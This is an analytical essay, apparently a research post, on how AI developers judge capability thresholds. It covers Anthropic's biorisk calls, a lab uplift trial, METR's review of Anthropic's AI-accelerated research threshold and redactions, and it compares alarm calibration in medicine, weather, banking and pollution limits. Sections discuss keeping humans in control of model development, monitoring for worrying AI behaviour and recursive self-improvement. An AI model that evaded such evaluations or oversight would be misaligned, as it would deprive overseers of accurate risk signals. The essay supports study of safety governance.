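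The critical failures and the experts' doubts make it plausible that these models really were below the threshold, but the evidence falls well short of strictly ruling the capability out. Anthropic decided that Opus 4 was too close to rule the capability out when it reached 90% of the cut-off in the trial with novices. Opus 4.5 reached more than 98% of the warning level in the trial with experts, and Anthropic still judged it to be below the threshold. The two cases aren't exactly alike, because a company may set a warning level well below the level it actually fears. Even so, a result that close was a good reason to run a larger trial.

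Anthropic's policy has since changed. According to *RSP Evaluations*, in 2026 the company places less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall judgements about risk. This is understandable when models get top marks on many of the tests. But it means uncertain results no longer trigger safeguards automatically, so more depends on the judgement of the people who write the risk assessment.

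### Whether the 2025 alarms were false

The best evidence on whether the biology alarms of 2025 were false comes from a trial in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet without AI or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. These models included Opus 4 and o3 from the start, but not ChatGPT agent.

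Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The core steps were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Nobody told participants which methods or materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

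Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed significance. More people with AI also reached nearly every intermediate step. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

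Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have somewhat reduced people's chances of success, had no effect, or more than doubled them. The estimate for the whole core sequence was similar, at 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

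These results somewhat support the view that the alarms were false. Anthropic had said that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and both intervals end below that. The results also suggest that written tests exaggerate how much AI helps a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a much smaller laboratory trial in 2024, with eight people, that also found no uplift.

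But the trial was too small to settle the question, given how difficult the tasks were. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so its result can't rule out an effect of that size.

The study also tested ordinary volunteers after four hours of AI training, whereas a determined attacker might practise for months. Of the volunteers with AI, 40% never uploaded an image for the model to examine. The tasks did not include obtaining the materials or setting up a laboratory, where a model might help more or less than it did with the bench work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk.

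A developer has to decide on safeguards before it knows whether they are needed, so even a precise estimate of average uplift wouldn't show whether the precaution was a mistake. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are worthwhile at a 1% chance of danger. The 95% interval leaves roughly a 2.5% chance that the uplift on a typical task is above 2.62. Someone who considered that much uplift dangerous could accept the trial's findings and still want the safeguards.

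Whether the earlier model needed the filters matters less in light of the models that followed. If Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons by April 2026, Anthropic would have needed the filters within a year anyway. At worst, it paid for them early and had time to improve them on a model that did not need them.

Anthropic may have helped pay for this evidence. In September 2025 it said it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. This was probably Hong and colleagues' trial, which both organisations funded. Each had one representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over its design. Developers benefit from a finding of low uplift because it makes their models look safer. But the researchers registered their main measure of success before the work began,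 so it would have been hard for anyone to choose a convenient one afterwards.

### What the alarms suggest about incentives

The three alarms with no reported delay to the main release all led to measures that a developer can add to a finished product. A Critical alarm is more expensive, because OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too. In biology, both companies had also spent months preparing their safeguards. A company that has already built a filter may find it easier to add it to another model than to prove that the model doesn't need it.

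Anthropic faces a harder choice on novel weapons because it might be unable to provide some of the protection it once planned. It has also accepted weaker evidence at this threshold that its models are safe enough. Developers may therefore raise alarms most readily when they already know how to release the model despite the alarm.

The pattern also has a more innocent explanation. As models improve, they reach lower thresholds before higher ones, and the lower ones require milder measures. Even a developer that ignored costs would therefore raise most of its early alarms where the required measures are mild. Anthropic's different treatment of the 2.53 and 1.97 results is harder to explain this way, but it is only one comparison between two small trials.

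Two of the decisions to clear a model are also hard to explain by cost alone. Anthropic had its new filters ready when it released Sonnet 4 and could have applied them at little extra expense. OpenAI could have rated GPT-5.2-Codex High and released it with added monitoring, as it did with the next model. In both cases the company treated two similar models differently, which suggests that the test results influenced its decisions.

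Astra is a stronger counterexample because OpenAI raised the alarm before its safeguards were ready and then stopped some of its own work. But OpenAI had already slowed down because of the Hugging Face breach, so the alarm probably disrupted its work less than it would have a few months earlier. The breach had also shown the company how damaging it could be to miss a dangerous capability.

OpenAI's later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra could be the best counterexample, because the company gave up a planned launch. It would be strongest if OpenAI held the model back because of a dangerous capability. If the reason was the model's behavior, the decision shows that OpenAI will accept a large loss for safety, but not that its capability thresholds can force it to.

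## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research in 2026

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research includes a number, unlike most capability thresholds. The company reaches it if AI helps it make two years' progress in one. The worry is that models could become dangerous faster than people can make them safe. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that Anthropic warned investors that faster research could outrun its ability to develop, test and introduce safety measures.

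During 2026, estimates of Anthropic's acceleration rose to just below 2. The number in the definition was then little help, because nobody could measure the acceleration precisely enough to tell whether it had reached the threshold.

### Two routes to the threshold

Zinner quotes the current policy, which gives two ways to reach the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress across models at twice the baseline rate over a year. It must also be plausible that automating research or engineering, rather than adding staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even more if it continues.

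The policy's two baselines are the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The choice of baseline matters. Suppose a company's models would normally gain 10 points a year on some index, once gained 12 a year over a long stretch without AI, and now gain 21. The company has more than doubled its normal pace but has reached only 1.75 times its best pace without AI.

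Doubling progress is usually harder than doubling researchers' productivity, and the policy separates the two. Better tools might let a researcher write code and plan experiments twice as fast, but the experiments still have to wait for chips. If progress grew with the square root of productivity, for example, researchers would have to become four times as productive to double it. In a note written no later than July, METR called it plausible that AI had more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. A threshold for productivity might therefore have triggered months before this one did.

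The definition has changed. Anthropic's 2025 policy measured progress in effective training compute, which combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it, and its baseline was the average pace between early 2018 and early 2024. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the February edition. The current text instead compares Anthropic with its own pace. Other things being equal, a company's fastest period is harder to double than an average over several years.

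### A staff survey in February

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the argument did not adequately support the conclusion. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and METR objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people give poorly calibrated answers to surveys like this one, so someone who reports working twice as fast may not be. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small survey.

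METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it, which could be dangerous too. The threshold's second route covers this situation, but a survey about whether a model can replace people is a poor way to detect it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had since indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. If METR had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but its report had not shown this, and the better evidence came only after the model's release.

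### "Less than a factor of 2" in August

By August, Anthropic was relying less on what its staff said. In its new Risk Report, which covered February to July, the company wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code going into Anthropic's production systems.

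According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less confidence. The company's best task-based tests had saturated, so its main evidence was the overall rate of progress.

The rate of progress doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, but it believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. Whether that counts as a "substantial part" of the acceleration is debatable. If new training methods sped up progress in 2025, and AI found further improvements after the first ones ran out, someone could reasonably credit either the methods or AI.

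In September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1. The model's *System Card* (2026) said that it remained well below the ability of Anthropic's human researchers and accelerated internal research "in line with current trends". METR's outside testing was consistent with this. But being in line with the trend does not rule out crossing the threshold. The trend itself might have been taking the company over it, and a model that fits the trend perfectly can still complete a doubling.

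The published estimates of the speed-up were rising too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collects several of them in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The estimate was 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, and about 1.7 in the card for another model, Haiku.

### METR's two November reports

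On 5 November METR published two reports on Anthropic. One reviewed the research section of the August Risk Report, which METR's staff had read in unredacted form. Zinner reports that they calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the company's private figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers who worked on the question, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

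"Less than a factor of 2" was true, but it would also have been true of a factor of 1.2, so a reader of the public report couldn't have known that the company was within 2% of its own threshold. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

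For its other report, METR spent about eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff looked at test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and code, and internal surveys, and held around 15 interviews. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many test scores into one number.

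Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained AECI points at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering its other evidence as well, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

These estimates cover well-specified tasks that tests can score. Progress on vaguer work, such as deciding which research question is worth asking, could be slower. An index also has no natural unit, so twice as many points might not mean twice as much practical progress.

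METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and thought AI probably accounted for most of it by October 2026. It was less sure about late 2025, when other causes had probably played a large role. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gain came mainly from AI assisting people rather than doing research alone. This is why Anthropic could come close to the threshold by the second route while still being far from it by the first.

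METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next 12 months. It did not put much weight on this view, because its assessment of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail.

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The figures came from interviews and informal Slack polls, so METR's criticism of the February survey also applies to them, and METR found them hard to interpret. Even if staff overstated their productivity threefold, it would have risen by much more than the company's rate of progress.

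### What an estimate of 1.9 says about a limit of 2

The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and the limit is 2, so the true figure could be below the limit or at or above it. If the interval is treated as a rough guide to how likely different values are, with 1.9 as the central estimate, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more.

Under the rule for setting cut-offs by how bad each error is, a company facing a 40% chance should treat the threshold as reached if a miss is more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. The policy's other conditions, on causes and on the future trend, lower the probability. If they halved it to 20%, a miss would have to be more than four times as bad. Anyone who takes the danger seriously enough to have such a threshold would presumably agree that a miss is that much worse.

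Anthropic's policy has no guard band. One of the usual width, calculated from METR's interval, would have required the company to act at about 1.45, so the 1.5 in September's Opus 5.5 card would have been enough. The policy does allow Anthropic to act on what it expects, which serves a similar purpose, but the company decides how confident an expectation has to be.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues', wrote in November that, from her reading of their report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold. The METR researchers who leaned the other way were judging the position in July, so the two views don't necessarily conflict. The estimates were rising fast enough that a few months could change the answer.

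### What the redactions hide

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it. METR could publish its overall conclusions, describe the access it had been given, and disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic had also withheld from METR a small amount of information it considered too sensitive to share.

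The AECI result is therefore the part of the case that METR could show, and Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden part is stronger. That may be true, but the hidden evidence does not all support the same conclusion. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's summary, includes a warning that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

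Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worried about.

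That is a good reason to hide a training method, but a weaker one to hide how much acceleration the company expects. METR listed forecasts for future models among the things it couldn't discuss. A forecast of the overall rate, without the methods behind it, would give rivals little to copy, and they already know from METR that the rate has roughly doubled.

McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He was therefore publicly defending the decision to withhold evidence about a threshold he helps apply.

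METR is fairly independent. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. For this investigation, it also depended on Anthropic for nearly all its data. The two Anthropic employees it worked with most closely collected data and did some of the analysis. Their involvement probably improved the estimate, because METR regards them as the company's best-informed people on the subject, but it also means that an error in Anthropic's records could have gone directly into METR's figures.

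Outsiders could not easily have done the same work. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and that the rate otherwise didn't change. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included, and their scores weren't public until November.

### The determination in the prospectus

Anthropic disclosed its decision in the documents for its stock-market listing. Zinner's article, which credits a bot as co-author, compares three versions of the passage. In the original filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. UA.News describes the 2 November filing in similar terms and reports that Anthropic had not found that any current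 model exceeded the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had determined it met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models. It also removed the sentence about current models. It did not name those future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers had used the model to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Zinner reports that, in the system card, Anthropic did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The company also thought the model was not close to replacing its researchers.

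Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But the second route concerns the pace from one model to the next, not any single model, so a company could find every model below the threshold while the pace doubled. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz objects to the verdict on Mythos 5.2 because METR had estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 only days earlier. He accepts the card's conclusion on novel weapons, so he doesn't object to every finding that a model is below a threshold.

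Relying on expectations makes sense for this danger because test scores only show how fast a company was making progress while it developed models it has now finished. By the time the scores confirm that this pace has doubled, the next models are already in training, perhaps with much more help from AI. A company that waited for confirmation would apply its safety measures only after its research had already sped up.

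Outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a score. METR could at least examine the 1.97 figure, because it came from data about existing models. Outsiders can't assess the November determination that way without the forecasts.

### What changed after the threshold was met

The threshold does not require Anthropic to stop or slow its research. According to Zinner, the policy has the company record critical AI-development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended. It wants its own testers to find more jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find flaws. The policy includes more demanding measures only as recommendations for the whole industry,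 which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

A careful developer would do most of these things anyway, and some may not be ready in time. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic writes that after early discussions it is sceptical about moving to isolated networks within the next one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. UA.News reports that the company was considering a policy change to keep people in control of model development. It did not expect at the time to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. On 5 November McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on the speed of Anthropic's progress, its position under the policy and new safety measures. A week later Zinner found no separate announcement of the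 determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

The alarm therefore placed little burden on Anthropic, at least at first, and no one has reported that it delayed a product. So the case is a poor test of whether Anthropic would declare a threshold met if that meant holding back a model.

### Motivated delay or honest uncertainty

Anthropic behaved much as a company might if it wanted to delay an awkward finding. It updated the threshold's definition sometime between February and August, and METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed the threshold by mid-July. In August it told the public that the acceleration was "less than a factor of 2" when its private figures implied 1.97. In September it described a new model as in line with the trend. It announced its determination in a long legal document, only after METR had made the acceleration public.

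Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts the payments due on its leases and purchase commitments at $70.7 billion over the year to September 2027. The share sale and a private placement were together meant to raise up to $90.4 billion. A company in that position would not want a safety finding to frighten investors or regulators.

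But the timing is hard to reconcile with a simple cover-up. If Anthropic had wanted to protect the share sale, it could have waited until the sale was over. Instead, it made the determination on the day it set a price range, when investors could still back out. It could also have cited METR's central estimate of 1.9, which was below 2, and nobody could have proved it wrong.

Anthropic had invited METR as well. McCandlish wrote that the process began earlier in the year because the company expected progress to keep accelerating. Anthropic gave METR data that no outsider could have required it to share, and let METR publish its conclusion that Anthropic's report had understated the problem. The speed had surprised other well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15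 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic may have had less flattering reasons for its candour. Leaving a known risk out of a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, and after 5 November Anthropic could hardly have claimed not to know. The finding may also have appealed to some investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the original filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. An investor who believed in that plan would see meeting the threshold as progress.

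The announcement doesn't seem to have hurt the sale. On 17 November, Anthropic still gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). tv3.lt's *„Claude“ kūrėja žengia į biržą* reports that the company then sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, or about $83 each, which is above that range. Many things affect a share price, so this doesn't show that investors welcomed the finding.

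Honest uncertainty adequately explains the August verdict, since most of the researchers who had seen the private figures also leaned towards "not crossed". But the public still had to wait for METR to reveal how close the call was, which uncertainty does not explain. Anthropic could have published the figure of 1.97, or even "just under 2", without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

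The dates of the forecasts would help distinguish between the two explanations. The policy requires only that Anthropic expect a doubling, so the threshold was met as soon as it expected one and the other conditions held. The November determination came at about the right time if Anthropic's August forecasts kept the pace below 2x and newer results then raised them, but three months late if the August forecasts already showed a doubling. Anthropic has those forecasts and METR saw at least some of them, but METR can't describe their contents because of the redactions.

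## How thresholds are calibrated in medicine, weather warning, banking and pollution control

Outsiders can't yet tell whether Anthropic's alarm about AI-accelerated research came on time. Radiologists who screen women for breast cancer find out within about a year whether an alarm was right, and tornado forecasters often find out the same day. Both can calibrate their thresholds by comparing past alarms with what happened and moving the threshold if false alarms or misses are too common.

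Feedback is less useful if the people who control a threshold care about only one kind of error. Banks that report suspicious transactions have strong reasons to avoid misses but weak reasons to avoid false alarms. Chemical companies and polluting factories have the opposite incentives. Chemical companies helped write the limits on what workers could breathe, and factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired the people who measured their pollution.

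### Mammograms in two countries

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman without symptoms. A radiologist decides whether the image looks suspicious enough to recall her for more tests. If she does not have cancer, the recall was a false alarm.

In 2003 Rebecca Smith-Bindman of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and her colleagues compared screening in the United States and Britain. They had data on 5.5 million mammograms of women aged 50 and older, 27,612 of whom received a cancer diagnosis within 12 months, according to Scientific American's *Doctors Conduct More Breast Cancer Tests But Don't Detect More Cancer*. American doctors recalled women about twice as often as British doctors did, yet found cancer at about the same rate. Smith-Bindman and her colleagues reported these results for women aged 50 to 54 at their first screening:

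| Programme | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 screenings |
|---|---|---|
| American screening centres in a research consortium | 14.4% | 5.8 |
| American federal programme for women on low incomes | 12.5% | 5.9 |
| British National Health Service | 7.6% | 6.3 |

In the American research consortium, about 24 women had a false alarm for every cancer found. In Britain the number was about 11.

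The British programme was probably better at telling women with cancer from healthy women, because American radiologists raised more false alarms without finding more cancers. If they had been as skilled as the British and just used a lower cut-off, they should have found more. The two groups of women may also have differed in ways the comparison missed. This conclusion requires both the recall rate and the detection rate. Judged on the recall rate alone, American screening would have looked more cautious, and perhaps safer.

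The study could separate cancers from false alarms because the women's medical records continued after the screening. It counted a cancer if one was found within 12 months of a suspicious mammogram. Health services can also look for misses by checking which women developed cancer soon after a radiologist had cleared them. These checks are imperfect because screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, and these count as successes. But a service that screens many thousands of women a year can still see whether a change in its cut-off has helped.

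Britain's National Health Service had set targets for high detection and low recall in breast screening, and had met them, according to UCSF's *US doctors perform more than twice as many surgical biopsies* (2003). American clinics had to comply with a federal quality law, but it gave no specific guidelines for interpreting the images, so in effect each radiologist chose a cut-off. Among American screening programmes, the share of mammograms judged abnormal has ranged from about 2% to more than 50%. In a summary for Swedish doctors, *Jämförelse mellan screeningmammografi i USA och Storbritannien*, Leifland (2004) was surprised that the researchers didn't recommend a national quality programme like Britain's for the United States.

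Lawsuits may be another reason for the high American recall rate. UCSF points out that malpractice claims are more common in the United States. A patient whose cancer was missed may sue, while a healthy woman recalled unnecessarily has much less to sue over. Radiologists who worry about being sued therefore have a private reason to choose a lower cut-off for recall. AI developers are expected to move their thresholds in the opposite direction, because they bear most of the losses from a false alarm. But we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gap in recall rates comes from lawsuits, because the two countries also differ in training and supervision.

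Women who are screened might not object to a low cut-off. Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, in *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results*, surveyed 479 American women with no history of breast cancer. Of these, 63% considered 500 or more false alarms acceptable for each life saved, and 37% would have accepted 10,000 or more. Both false alarms and missed cancers would harm these women, so their view of the trade-off deserves more weight than a radiologist's fear of a lawsuit. But their view only supports accepting false alarms that save lives, and the extra American recalls didn't find extra cancers.

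The gap doesn't seem to be limited to Britain. AuntMinnieEurope's *Study finds higher breast recall rates in US vs Denmark* reports a later comparison in which American doctors recalled 17.6% of women at their first screening, while two Danish programmes recalled 3% to 4%. Women in both countries were about equally likely to have a cancer detected by screening before it caused symptoms.

### Tornado warnings and the cost of crying wolf

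In the United States, the National Weather Service, a government agency, decides when to issue a tornado warning. It doesn't lose sales when it issues one. The public bears the consequences of both kinds of error, since people spend time sheltering from tornadoes that never come, and some are killed or injured by tornadoes that arrive without warning.

About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). A warning counts as false if nobody confirms that a tornado touched down in the warned area while the warning was in effect. Forecasters can usually tell quickly, although a weak tornado over empty fields at night may leave too little damage for anyone to notice.

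*The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that between 1996 and 2004 people spent an average of 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings, worth $2.7 billion. If false alarms accounted for three-quarters of those hours, they cost about $2 billion a year. At the time, the Weather Service issued warnings for whole counties, so many people were warned about storms nowhere near them. Storm-based warnings, which cover a smaller area around the storm, reduce this cost without requiring forecasters to miss more tornadoes.

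False alarms could also lead to deaths if people stop responding to warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) tested this by comparing tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that turn out to be false. They used a regression to hold other factors constant. An increase of one standard deviation in an area's ratio (roughly the typical difference between areas) raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

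If a false alarm makes the next true alarm less effective, the best cut-off is higher than it would otherwise be. Simmons and Sutter also found that longer notice saved lives, and that this effect was about as large as the effect of false alarms. They concluded that the Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties just by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse.

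Lim and colleagues found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether residents took protective action. Most people overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio did not correlate with the actual ratio. Those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

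One study relies on a survey, in which people may misremember or misreport their behaviour. The other uses deaths and injuries, which are much harder to get wrong, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and a regression can't adjust for differences nobody has measured. False alarms probably weaken people's responses to later warnings, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

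The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing warnings, although their skill has not changed. This has led to fewer false alarms, more missed tornadoes and less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that the change had merit because tornadoes are more likely to kill people in areas with many false alarms. His 2009 results give it only weak support, since they suggest that the lives saved by fewer false alarms would roughly equal those lost through shorter notice. Researchers will be able to check the effect by comparing casualty figures from before and after the change.

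### When banks report too much

Banks must report to the authorities any transaction they suspect is money laundering (disguising money from crime). Most false alarms cost a bank little, because it just fills in a form that an investigator then has to deal with. But if the bank doesn't report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, it may have to pay a large fine.

Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, built a mathematical model of how banks report suspicious transactions to the government. The bank knows how suspicious a transaction looks, but the government doesn't. The government uses the reports to choose which cases to investigate. It can punish a bank for missing a case but can't easily tell whether the bank really found a reported transaction suspicious.

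The bank therefore reports a transaction whenever:

chance that it is laundering × expected fine for not reporting it > cost of making a report

A higher fine lowers the bank's reporting threshold, so the bank reports transactions that are less likely to involve laundering. Up to a point this is useful, because a bank that faced no fine might report nothing. Beyond that point, the extra reports cover less and less suspicious transactions and make it harder for the government to pick out the important reports.

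In an invented example, a bank handles a million transactions, of which 100 are money laundering. It considers 1,000 of the million highly suspicious, and 60 of these are laundering. Another 20,000 are mildly suspicious, and 30 of these are laundering. The other 979,000 look ordinary and include the last 10 cases. Each report costs the bank $50. Investigators have time to examine 500 reports, which they choose at random because all the reports look alike.

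| Expected fine for a missed case | Reports | Laundering cases among them | Cases investigators find |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $5,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 30 |
| $100,000 | 21,000 | 90 | About 2 |
| $5 million | 1,000,000 | 100 | Almost none |

When the fine rises from $5,000 to $100,000, investigators find about 2 cases instead of 30. The bank still appears to be doing a better job, because it misses 10 cases instead of 40. With the largest fine, the bank misses nothing, and its reports contain no more information than a list of all its transactions.

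Takáts suggests reducing the fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of $1,000 would lead the bank to again report only the 1,000 highly suspicious transactions, even with an expected fine of $100,000. The fee makes the bank pay part of the cost of a false alarm. Investigators could also do better if banks honestly ranked their reports by suspicion, but a bank that fears a fine might not want a record of having ranked a real case near the bottom.

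Takáts found the available evidence consistent with his model. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) also found that reporting had increased in most countries while the quality of the information had fallen, because banks and others feared penalties for not reporting. This happened even though the United States and Europe had changed their rules to prevent over-reporting. The Netherlands avoided the problem.

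Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in banks' reporting after inspections with changes at other banks. Inspections led to more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which more pressure helps when banks report too little and hurts only when they already report too much. Some of the Italian banks may have been reporting too little.

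The best level of reporting is hard to determine because the outcomes are mostly unknown. Investigators learn the truth about some of the transactions they examine but much less about the ones nobody reported, so they can't easily count misses or estimate how much laundering there is.

A government that fined AI developers only for misses could cause a similar problem. Developers might protect themselves by declaring almost every new model dangerous, and officials would learn little from the declarations. This is unlikely while a false alarm can delay a product worth billions of dollars. It becomes more likely if the required safeguards are cheap enough to apply to every model, as a bank can fill in a form for everything. Applying them to every model might be fine if they worked well and bothered few users, but the threshold would no longer show which models need special attention.

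### Workplace limits that followed industry practice

The most influential limits for chemicals in workplace air come from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH). Despite its name, ACGIH is a voluntary organisation with no formal ties to the government. It calls its limits "threshold limit values" and defines them as concentrations it believes nearly all workers can breathe day after day without ill effects. In 1970, American law made almost all of ACGIH's 1968 list enforceable, and many other countries adopted its limits too.

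If a workplace exposure limit is too low, companies spend money on ventilation they don't need, and if it is too high, workers get ill. Companies may pay some compensation for the illness, but a high limit also helps them in court. *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (Castleman and Ziem, 1988) describes how manufacturers argued that they could not have foreseen the harm because exposures below the limit had seemed safe.

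Castleman and Ziem reviewed ACGIH's published reasons for its limits in 1986, which covered just under 600 substances. For 104 of them, the committee had relied heavily on unpublished information from companies, and for 15 of those it had used nothing else. Castleman and Ziem tried to get copies of the unpublished material but found far less than half of it. The committee's former chairman, Herbert Stokinger, admitted that some of the information had come by telephone and that nobody had ever written it down.

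Company employees also served on the committee. In the 1970s, a toxicologist from Dow Chemical and an industrial hygienist from DuPont were mainly responsible for drafting limits on major products of their own companies. When committee member Hervey Elkins retired in 1975, he complained that industry representatives often recommended limits far above the levels at which their own plants took action. One had apparently proposed 100 parts per million for ethylene glycol, a concentration that volunteers at rest found intolerable within minutes.

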